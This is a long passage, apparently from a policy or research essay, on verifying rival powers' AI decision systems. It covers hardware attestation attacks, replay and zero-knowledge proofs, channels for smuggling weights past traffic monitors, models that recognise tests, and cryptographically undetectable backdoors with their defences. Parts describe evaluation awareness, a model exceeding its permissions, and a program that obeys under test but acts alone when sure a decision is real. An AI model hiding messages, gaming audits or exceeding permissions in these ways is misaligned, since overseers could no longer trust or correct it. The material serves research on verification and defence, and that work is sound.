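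*Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's system that doesn't require physical access to the machine. The attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though important memory protections were never switched on. The attacker can then forge valid reports.

Attestation shows what software is running but not where, so B can mislead A even if nobody has broken the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verifies a genuine machine but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. B could similarly have a machine running the agreed program respond to A's checks while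 another machine made the decisions.

If B can forge reports, A receives the same signal whichever program B runs. Duclaux and colleagues proved that inspection changes nothing when deviation is undetectable in this way. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying a processor's location, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Powers would have to add inspectors, seals and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the right standard is for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari reviews, those most needed for treaties are also the least developed.

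### Replaying a sample of the work

A can avoid trusting B's chips by repeating some of their computations. B records each input, output and random seed. A picks some of the records, reruns the program elsewhere with the same inputs and seeds, and compares the outputs. This requires only enough computing to rerun the sample, plus storage for the records.

Checking is difficult because language models often don't give exactly the same output twice. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer rounds after each step from the left, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and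 then everything after that word may change too.

One response is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) replays the model with the original run's random numbers and detects even subtle changes to its configuration. The paper did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits in advance to a full-precision model and to the scores behind each choice of word. An audit then checks that the scores are within a normal distance of those the model would have produced.

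But this tolerance lets B hide messages in its output. When two words are almost equally likely, the replay will accept either, so B can choose between them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) can get through a good replay check this way.

Exact replay would close this gap, and it is becoming practical. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published fast software that makes a large model deterministic. A might not need the same type of chip as B, because *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a program, Hawkeye, that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor.

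*ReplayAudit* applies replay to fine-tuning, additional training that B might use to alter a model after showing it to A. The trainer seals records that rank the training intervals by their loss and by how much they changed the weights, and the auditor uses these rankings to choose which intervals to repeat. The auditor sees the model's full state, which a rival power is unlikely to allow without further protection. Replay also can't detect work that B never recorded.

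### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the weights behind a published commitment produced a certain output from a certain input and random seed. The verifier can check this without the weights or a trusted chip.

B turns the computation into equations, one or more for each small step, and commits to all the intermediate values with hashes. The protocol combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere only if they all hold. If any equation fails, the polynomial can be zero at no more than a fraction *d*/*N* of the points, where *d* is its degree and each coordinate of a point comes from a set of *N* numbers. When *N* is much larger than *d*, checking one random point will almost certainly expose the error. B can't choose the point, because it comes from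 a hash of everything B has committed to so far.

These systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, which leaves an opening for fraud. If the prime were 7, the false equation 3 × 5 = 1 would pass, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime near 2³¹ and adds checks that keep both sides of every equation too small for this to happen. The chance that a false step gets through on one attempt is roughly 2⁻¹⁰³.

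Proving a model's run has become much faster. In 2024, the best systems took up to fifteen minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving a 16,384-token run takes 398 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof of the shorter run is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

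Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens a second on one chip, and by default each proof covers 1,024 tokens and checks only the token that follows them. At that rate, each checked token takes about nine seconds. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

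A fiftyfold or even a hundredfold overhead hardly matters for a decision that comes up once a year, but proving everything B's AI does would multiply B's computing bill by the same factor. The powers could therefore demand proofs for every vote and order concerning an irreversible step, and check a sample of the rest by replay.

B could still cheat while producing a valid proof. FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete, so if the program answered "release the organism only after three approvals", B could submit just "release the organism". FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks both the stopping point and the sampling. It takes its random seed from a number the client supplies, which prevents B from running the program a hundred times and submitting the one answer it likes.

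Sable's proof also covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, not the original, so B would have to make its decisions with that version. The whole-number version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86% of positions, although newer models lose less than two points on standard tests after the same conversion. The proving software could also contain errors. Anthropic and its collaborators proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

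Committing to the weights is a separate step, needed only occasionally. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

### Why rivals struggle to trust any one chip

Attestation would be much more useful if the five powers could agree on a chip. Each fears that a chip another power designed or made might give false evidence on its maker's behalf, or secretly send its maker the weights the chip is supposed to protect.

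Inspection can't settle either fear. A factory can add a hidden function to a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, and ordinary optical inspection won't find the change because the layout stays the same. *Verifiable semiconductor manufacturing*, a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concludes that no single technique for verifying chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey covers altered transistors, malicious circuit designs bought from suppliers, and the substitution of one chip for another inside the package, none of which a software update can remove.

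Software has a similar problem, which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine code. Thompson explained how to alter one so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code, and inserts both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong, but every login program the compiler produces still accepts the secret password.

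The powers have a partial defence against this. David A. Wheeler later showed that a suspect compiler can be tested by compiling its source with an independent compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final output should match it exactly. Each of the five powers could repeat the test with its own compiler. No equally easy test exists for chips, because rebuilding a chip from its design takes much longer than recompiling a program.

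Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI. Over decades of talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both would trust to examine secret weapons, because each suspected the other's electronics.

### Recording a data centre's traffic without a shared chip

Cankaya and colleagues start from that stalemate. In their design, each side uses processors it trusts, and can watch what the other side's processors send. They aim to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that B can't run secret work there and get the results out unnoticed.

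The device that connects the sides is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two copies. It has no electronics, so there is no circuit to corrupt. Optical isolators, which let light pass in only one direction, keep either side from interfering with the other's copy. An outgoing message takes the following route:

1. A filter rewrites every part of the message's header that B could have used to carry a code, such as port numbers and padding.
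2. The filter holds the message and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in the timing.
3. A's processor hashes the contents and sends only the hash to A. B watches that line through a splitter, computes the same hash and confirms that nothing else has left.
4. B's own device retimes the hashes, in case A's processor is signalling through their timing. A watches this device through another splitter.

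The filter needs random numbers for the header fields, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore generate them jointly. Each has a device that picks a number and commits to it before either number is known. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the result is random, and both can check that the filter used it. If every power contributed a number, the same procedure could supply the shared random stream that the simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues need. A party could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the others', so the agreement should treat a refusal as a violation.

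B keeps the full text of all its traffic. Later, A picks some of the stored hashes, and B must send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and recomputes the hash. B can't alter a record once its hash is stored, because the hash would no longer match.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 challenges all miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so A detects the fraud 96% of the time. This probability doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic. Raising it to 99% takes about 4,600 challenges. If only 0.01% of the records are false, a 96% chance of detection takes about 32,000 challenges.

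Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of traffic at a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They also address the risk that A could uncover B's short messages by hashing millions of likely ones and looking for matches. In a month, a single specialised chip could find any plausible message of fewer than about seven tokens. Hashing longer stretches of traffic together prevents this.

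B would still have some ways to get information out:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in the AI's answers | 40 megabits a second from 200,000 chips | Exact replay |
| Number of messages in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window | A fixed number for each connection |
| Order of messages from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
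| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Screening for unusual failure rates |

Exact replay matters a great deal here because B could smuggle out a terabyte of weights in under three days at 40 megabits a second. That rate assumes the data centre runs at full capacity and B controls every answer.

Nobody has yet built the device. It would cover only the fibres that pass through it, so the proposal relies on guards and inspections to rule out hidden radios or signals through the power supply. The device wouldn't limit hidden incoming messages, show whether recorded work was legal, or find undeclared computers elsewhere.

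For irreversible steps, the most serious gap is that the design may not stop very short messages. It aims to stop B from exporting large results, and Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every single bit is probably futile. An order to act alone may be only one bit long, so the faked-failure channel could carry it easily. Random challenges would not help, because if each hash covers 150 messages, the data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 115 billion hashes a day, and 3,200 challenges would have about one chance in 36 million of hitting a single false record. The powers would have to send all orders through a separate, declared channel and check every one. The traffic records would still be useful, because they could show that B wasn't running a large secret planning system.

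### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A power that opened its decision program to rivals would also show them how to predict, copy or attack it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. The strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example kept the inspectors out for the same reason.

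Nuclear disarmament has the same problem, since an inspector must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspector sends neutrons through the warhead onto an array of detectors. Beforehand, the warhead's owner secretly loads each detector with *N* − *n* counts, where *n* is the number of neutrons that would reach it through a genuine warhead. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up reading *N*, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a uniform image that doesn't show the design. A fake that lets a different number of neutrons through to a detector changes that detector's reading.

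The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two identical sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the submitted warhead and which on a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. If the owner has loaded one set to suit the fake, the inspector will use that set on the reference warhead half the time and expose the fraud. After ten rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel and contain no electronics, so this method too needs no trusted chip.

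For AI, a hash can show that two files match without revealing either, but it is harder to show that the hidden program produced a particular decision. FlashProve does this while keeping the weights secret, though one commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

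Replay can protect secrets too, if it takes place in a sealed facility that releases only a verdict. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that all sides have verified, and simple verification hardware in the data centres under inspection. They think this could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, where states guard their secrets most closely. That difficulty matters here because the powers in question have put AI in charge of force.

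### When AI finds weaknesses in the cryptography

Every method in this section assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve. AMD's attestation reports rely on the ECDSA signature scheme, and the traffic records and proofs rely on hash functions. AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in such schemes.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack after 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. It effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a strength of 128 bits, this reduces the work of breaking a key from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no damage.

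The next case involved cryptography already in use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 2026, the two companies announced that unreleased models at each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld the methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and believed the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

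Both companies chose to disclose their findings, but a power whose AI made a similar discovery would have strong reason to keep it secret. If it could forge a rival chip maker's signatures, it could produce attestation reports that looked genuine for any program, without touching a chip. If it could find two records with the same hash, it could send one out of the data centre and show inspectors the other. The power with the strongest AI would probably be the first able to cheat like this, and the others might not be able to tell.

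The powers could require every report to carry two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. They could also agree in advance on how to replace an algorithm quickly, and move to the newer standards now. But HAWK was one of the newer designs, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding its weakness. Seals, cameras and inspectors don't depend on this mathematics, which is a good reason to keep them even where a proof seems to make them unnecessary.

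## Checking what the program will do

Even if A accepts that B's published program makes B's decisions, A still has to check that the program follows the shared rule on every input that matters. How hard this is depends on how B built the program. If it is short, explicit code, A can prove facts about it. A large neural network has no instructions to read, only weights, so A has to test it, examine its internal activity or find out how B trained it.

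### Proving that a program follows the rule

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. This result is called Rice's theorem.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever order an irreversible step without three approvals. Suppose A had such a checker. A could take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P and then orders the step without approval. The new program would break the rule if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

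The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program B might write, but A may still be able to prove that a particular program follows the rule. The powers can agree to accept only programs that come with a proof. They would then reject any program that follows the rule but has no proof.

The three-of-five rule needs very little code:

1. Discard every message that lacks a valid signature from one of the five powers, or that doesn't approve this exact proposal.
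2. Count how many different powers signed the remaining messages.
3. If the count is at least three, output "act". Otherwise, output "refrain".

Once the program has reduced the messages to five yes-or-no votes, only 32 cases are possible, and 16 of them approve the step. A person could check all 32 by hand. But there is no limit to the messages a power might send, so the first two lines need a proof. It must show that, for every list of messages, the program outputs "act" if and only if the list contains valid approvals of this proposal from at least three different powers. The "only if" part rules out B getting the step approved by sending C's approval twice or reusing one from last year. The "if" part rules out the program blocking a step that three powers have approved.

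AI has made such proofs much easier to produce, as the largely AI-written Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues show. Anyone who wants to rely on their results only has to trust Lean's proof checker and an existing library of logic, and read ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean. The vote counter should need a far shorter proof, because it doesn't reason about other programs' proofs. Each of the five powers could have its own AI write one.

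A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. If the theorem left out the words "of this proposal", Lean would accept a program that added up approvals of three different proposals. The proof also covers only the source code, so a compiler like Thompson's could still produce machine code that behaves differently.

### False inputs to a faithful rule

The proof shows that the program counts votes correctly. It does not cover the estimates behind the votes, which would come from large neural networks, so B can exploit this gap without breaking the rule.

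In the earlier five-power example, a harmful step with a true value of −1 passes 3% of the time if everyone votes honestly. If B always votes for it, only two of the other four have to make a mistake, and it passes 12% of the time. B can raise the chance much further by corrupting the evidence, and every signature will still be valid and the theorem will still hold. Suppose the step is releasing an engineered organism, and everyone relies on B's trial data. If B alters the data enough to raise every power's estimate by 0.5, the step passes 17% of the time even if B votes honestly. If B raises the estimates by 1, it passes half the time.

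The powers could require at least two of them to repeat the trials independently and commit to their results before seeing anyone else's. This works for an organism that others can grow, but less well for facts that only B can observe, such as what happened inside its laboratory.

B's program must also recognise which actions need a vote. If it classifies the release as a field trial, it will never call the vote counter. Deciding whether an action is irreversible takes judgment, so the powers would use a neural network for it, and they would have to check that network.

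### Testing a model that may recognise the test

The obvious check is to put the network in many situations and see what it does. If A runs *n* tests and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that the network breaks the rule in fewer than about 3/*n* of such situations. For example, 3,000 tests without a violation imply a rate below 0.1%. This holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the network will really face, and the network behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use.

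Current models may behave differently in a test than in real use, because they often notice that they are being tested. Fortune's *I think you’re testing me* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed to make its scenarios more realistic.

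The problem had grown by September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that never went beyond the authorised target in a new test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set called ExploitGym and planted a second "flag", the string that counts as a solution, in the software around the test. It objects that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests.

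Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, had a similar concern. According to the online publication Transformer, the model mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the true rate may be even higher because it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

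Unlike those models, B's might have been built to deceive an inspector. A program that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test would be fairly easy to catch. If it recognised 90% of tests, it would have a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests. A more careful program would obey by default and act alone only when it was sure the decision was real.

The program might easily be sure that a vote is real, because real votes arrive with valid signatures from the other powers, which A can't forge for a private test. The five powers would therefore have to sign test proposals together and send them to every program regularly, in the same format as real ones. Testers can also have another AI model play out each scenario and rewind the conversation when the program seems to suspect a test. But no tester can fake everything the program might check, such as whether a war has really started.

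### Looking inside the network

If A has B's weights, it can look for a hidden objective directly, using methods from interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. They measure how well their methods find hidden objectives by planting one in a model and then auditing the model.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a model's internal activity using features found in a panel of other models, then examines whatever those features can't explain. The researchers gave two models, one from the Mistral family and one from Qwen, three objectives: promoting an invented dessert, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. In the unexplained activity, they found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued its objective as in control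 answers. Suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. But the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective, whereas A would not know which prompts to use on B's program.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) tests a method for exposing hidden behaviour by retraining only a small set of a model's parameters. The researchers started with 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. They decided in advance to keep only models that showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. The method worked on all seven models that qualified.

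Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. The screening made for a clean experiment, but it removed the models whose hidden behaviour was hardest to bring out, which are the ones a careful cheat would want its program to resemble. B would probably also train its program against every audit method it knew about.

Asking the program is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters to Llama 3.3 70B, a model with no planted objective. The model falsely confessed on four of them, claiming, for example, to have a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users.

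Even a correct audit might not settle a dispute between powers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and any trained expert could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that interpretability can't yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept. If A's audit found a hidden objective in B's program, B's experts could dispute the interpretation, and the other three powers might not know whom to believe.

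### What the training history can rule out

A can also ask how B made the network. Even if A could verify every part of the training except the labels on the examples, B might have planted a backdoor by data poisoning. B could have added proposals containing a secret pattern and labelled them "approve", so that the trained network approves anything with that pattern.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that B can't keep such a pattern secret from a well-equipped defender. B trained a network to recognise the pattern from labelled examples. If A has as many labelled examples of its own, it can run the same training and get a network that recognises the pattern too. A pattern too hard to learn from examples would protect B from this, but B's own training couldn't have learned it either.

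Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. When the pattern was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem is to solve, neither did better than chance.

The result is of limited help to A, because A needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. A company whose model is attacked repeatedly can collect such examples, but B may need to use its backdoor only once. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, choose training inputs to suit the backdoor, or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

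### Backdoors that inspectors cannot detect

Those other routes allow much stronger backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show how to add one to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". The method uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. B could apply it as follows:

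1. B treats a small part of each input, such as the last digits of some sensor readings, as a possible signature on the rest.
2. B's program runs the original classifier and, alongside it, checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, the program gives the classifier's answer. If it is valid, the program gives whatever answer B wants.
4. To use the backdoor, B signs a proposal with its secret key and writes the signature into those digits.

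If A can only send inputs and see the answers, it can't tell this program from the original. To find even one input on which they differ, A would have to forge a signature. With a typical scheme, a random guess might succeed once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a billion tests a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of succeeding. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does nearly all cryptography. Seeing B use the backdoor wouldn't help A forge a new signature, because each signature works for only one message.

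With access to the weights, A still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but it might notice that the program contains a signature checker. The vote counter has a good reason to contain one, but the network that judges whether an organism is safe does not, so A could reject the program if it found one there.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector with all the weights, though only in simple networks with one hidden layer. In one design, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. B draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction built into it. Adding B's key to any input then reverses the sign of every signal leaving the first layer, which reverses the network's answer. A would have to solve lattice problems to tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, and researchers believe those problems are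 hard even for quantum computers. B runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But anyone who sees an input before and after B adds the key can subtract one from the other and learn the key.

#### Extensions to larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended full-access backdoors to networks of any design, provided that their makers obfuscate them after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might have honest reasons to do this, such as protecting its trade secrets. To cheat, B converts the network into a logic circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back into a network. The result looks just like an honest network obfuscated the same way.

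In one construction, a backdoored language model contains both an honest model and a malicious one, and a secret message in the prompt switches between them. The message could be a pattern of typing errors, with a correct spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that there is an efficient method of "indistinguishability obfuscation", and that someone can hide messages in text this way.

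*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* numbers into *m*. B picks a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws a matrix that turns *z* into numbers close to zero, so adding *z* to any input barely changes the output. The backdoored matrix doesn't stand out because honest random matrices have such lists too, though nobody can find them. An inspector with unlimited computing power could beat a guess only by a margin of around √(*m*/*n*), or about 1% if the layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred. This backdoor gives B less control than the others, because it makes the network give nearly the same output for two different proposals but doesn't let B choose that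 output.

The four constructions differ in what they cover and whom they can fool:

| Backdoor | Source | Networks covered | Hidden from | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Someone who can only run the model | No |
| Altered random numbers | Goldwasser and colleagues | Two simple types | Someone with all the weights | Yes |
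| Obfuscated network | Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if obfuscated | Someone with all the weights | No for classifiers, open for language models |
| Altered first layer | Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Someone with all the weights and unlimited computing | Yes |

These methods are becoming more practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor for standard image-recognition networks that worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time on a common set of test images. It reduced the networks' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper proves that nobody can distinguish a network with the backdoor from one without it that has random noise in its weights.

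None of these proofs covers a large language model that B trained in the usual way and handed over without obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation method far from practical, and the powers could refuse obfuscated programs. Most of the backdoors also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. If A's AI learned to solve lattice problems quickly, for example, it could detect the altered random numbers. But the lack of a proof for language models is not evidence that they are free of such backdoors, and the powers would be relying on B not having secretly found a way to plant one.

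### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers, in arithmetic that wraps round after 99, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the answers, 27 and 23. The 7s cancel and the result is 50. A maker who had corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the program never receives that question. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result will be right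 about 99% of the time.

The method requires turning one question into several random questions whose answers determine the original answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class that includes small decision trees. Nobody knows how to turn "is this organism safe to release?" into such questions, so the defence doesn't yet cover the judgments that matter most here.

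*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose backdoor must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the correct function from scratch. With realistic computing limits, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the permitted programs are complex enough to allow obfuscation. This gives the powers another reason to restrict the kinds of program they accept.

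#### Disturbing the input or the weights

Simpler defences try to break the backdoor by changing something it depends on. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the network's answers. This defeats any trigger that is much smaller than the noise. But if B knows how much noise to expect, it can design a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to stop that trigger might make the network useless. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest having another model correct the typing errors in each prompt. The powers could go further and use a program that none of them controls to reword every proposal. B would then need a trigger that survives rewording, such as an unusual combination of facts. Kalavasis and colleagues expect attackers to find ways round any particular fix.

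A could also train B's network a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this can fail completely. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under ordinary training, whatever the training is meant to achieve. A would at least notice that its training had no effect, which would be a good reason to reject the network.

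#### Retraining from an agreed recipe

The most thorough defence is to discard B's network and train a new one by a procedure that everyone can check. B could prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, or another power could repeat the training and compare the weights, if both powers' hardware gives identical results.

A trainer can plant the full-access backdoors by doctoring only the random numbers, so checking the computation is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, if at least one server is honest. Cankaya and colleagues use a similar joint method for their traffic filter.

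This covers backdoors that B plants through random numbers or by editing the weights, but not the training recipe itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the method works when the trainer provides only computing power, and that the problem is considerably harder when the trainer also provides the expertise. If B chose the training data, it could still poison the labels, and A could uncover this only with enough triggered examples. B could also choose training inputs to fit a secret pattern, a case Kaneko's result doesn't cover. The powers could close these gaps by choosing the data and the recipe together, but then they would be building one system jointly, and any of them might try to sabotage it.

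### Whether AI systems can read each other

So far A's inspectors have used roughly today's methods. The powers' AI systems might become much better at analysing networks, but they might also become harder to analyse. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that learned systems may stay opaque to each other even if they become far more capable than people. Progress has come mainly from training larger systems in richer environments, and the results may be as messy as brains. Early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant designs instead, which any similar system could read.

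Leskelä adds that humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge and trust one another, whereas AI systems trained separately may have little in common. Greater intelligence may not make up for this. People can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and they still understand little of how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* produce its behaviour.

Readers of the post disagreed. One thought that an advanced AI could probably verify another network's commitment, because examining a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. The same reader doubted the worm example, since researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. A would have B's weights, which are equivalent to those strengths, and could run the network as often as it liked. Another reader suggested that systems unable to interpret each other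 could simulate each other in invented situations, including ones that offered a chance to betray. This is again behavioural testing, which fails if the simulated system can tell that the situation is invented.

The evidence since then partly supports both sides. The reader's optimism seems reasonable if an objective emerged in training and nobody meant to hide it. Audits have found planted objectives in several models, and better AI should improve these audits. But the backdoor proofs show that a maker who sets out to hide something can make it practically impossible to find, at least in some kinds of network. B designs its program before A inspects it, so B can choose a kind of network that makes hiding easier.

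Leskelä also describes how opacity might decline. If transparent systems can make deals that opaque ones can't, AI systems have a reason to redesign themselves or their successors so that others can read them. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and later ones would be much better. Powers could speed this up by accepting only designs that are easy to inspect, even if those designs perform somewhat worse. For decisions that come up perhaps once a year, they could use a slower or less capable system, as long as its estimates were good enough to vote on.

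## Building one decision system together

The powers could build a new system together and let it decide on irreversible steps, instead of inspecting each other's systems. In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies. Companies can trade, which requires negotiating and enforcing contracts, or merge, which leaves the owners to watch managers who have interests of their own. Two AI systems could merge by building a third that pursues a mix of their goals, then giving it everything they control. The new system would have no interests of its own, so the old systems would only need to check it once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving which program an existing system runs.

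### How joint construction would work

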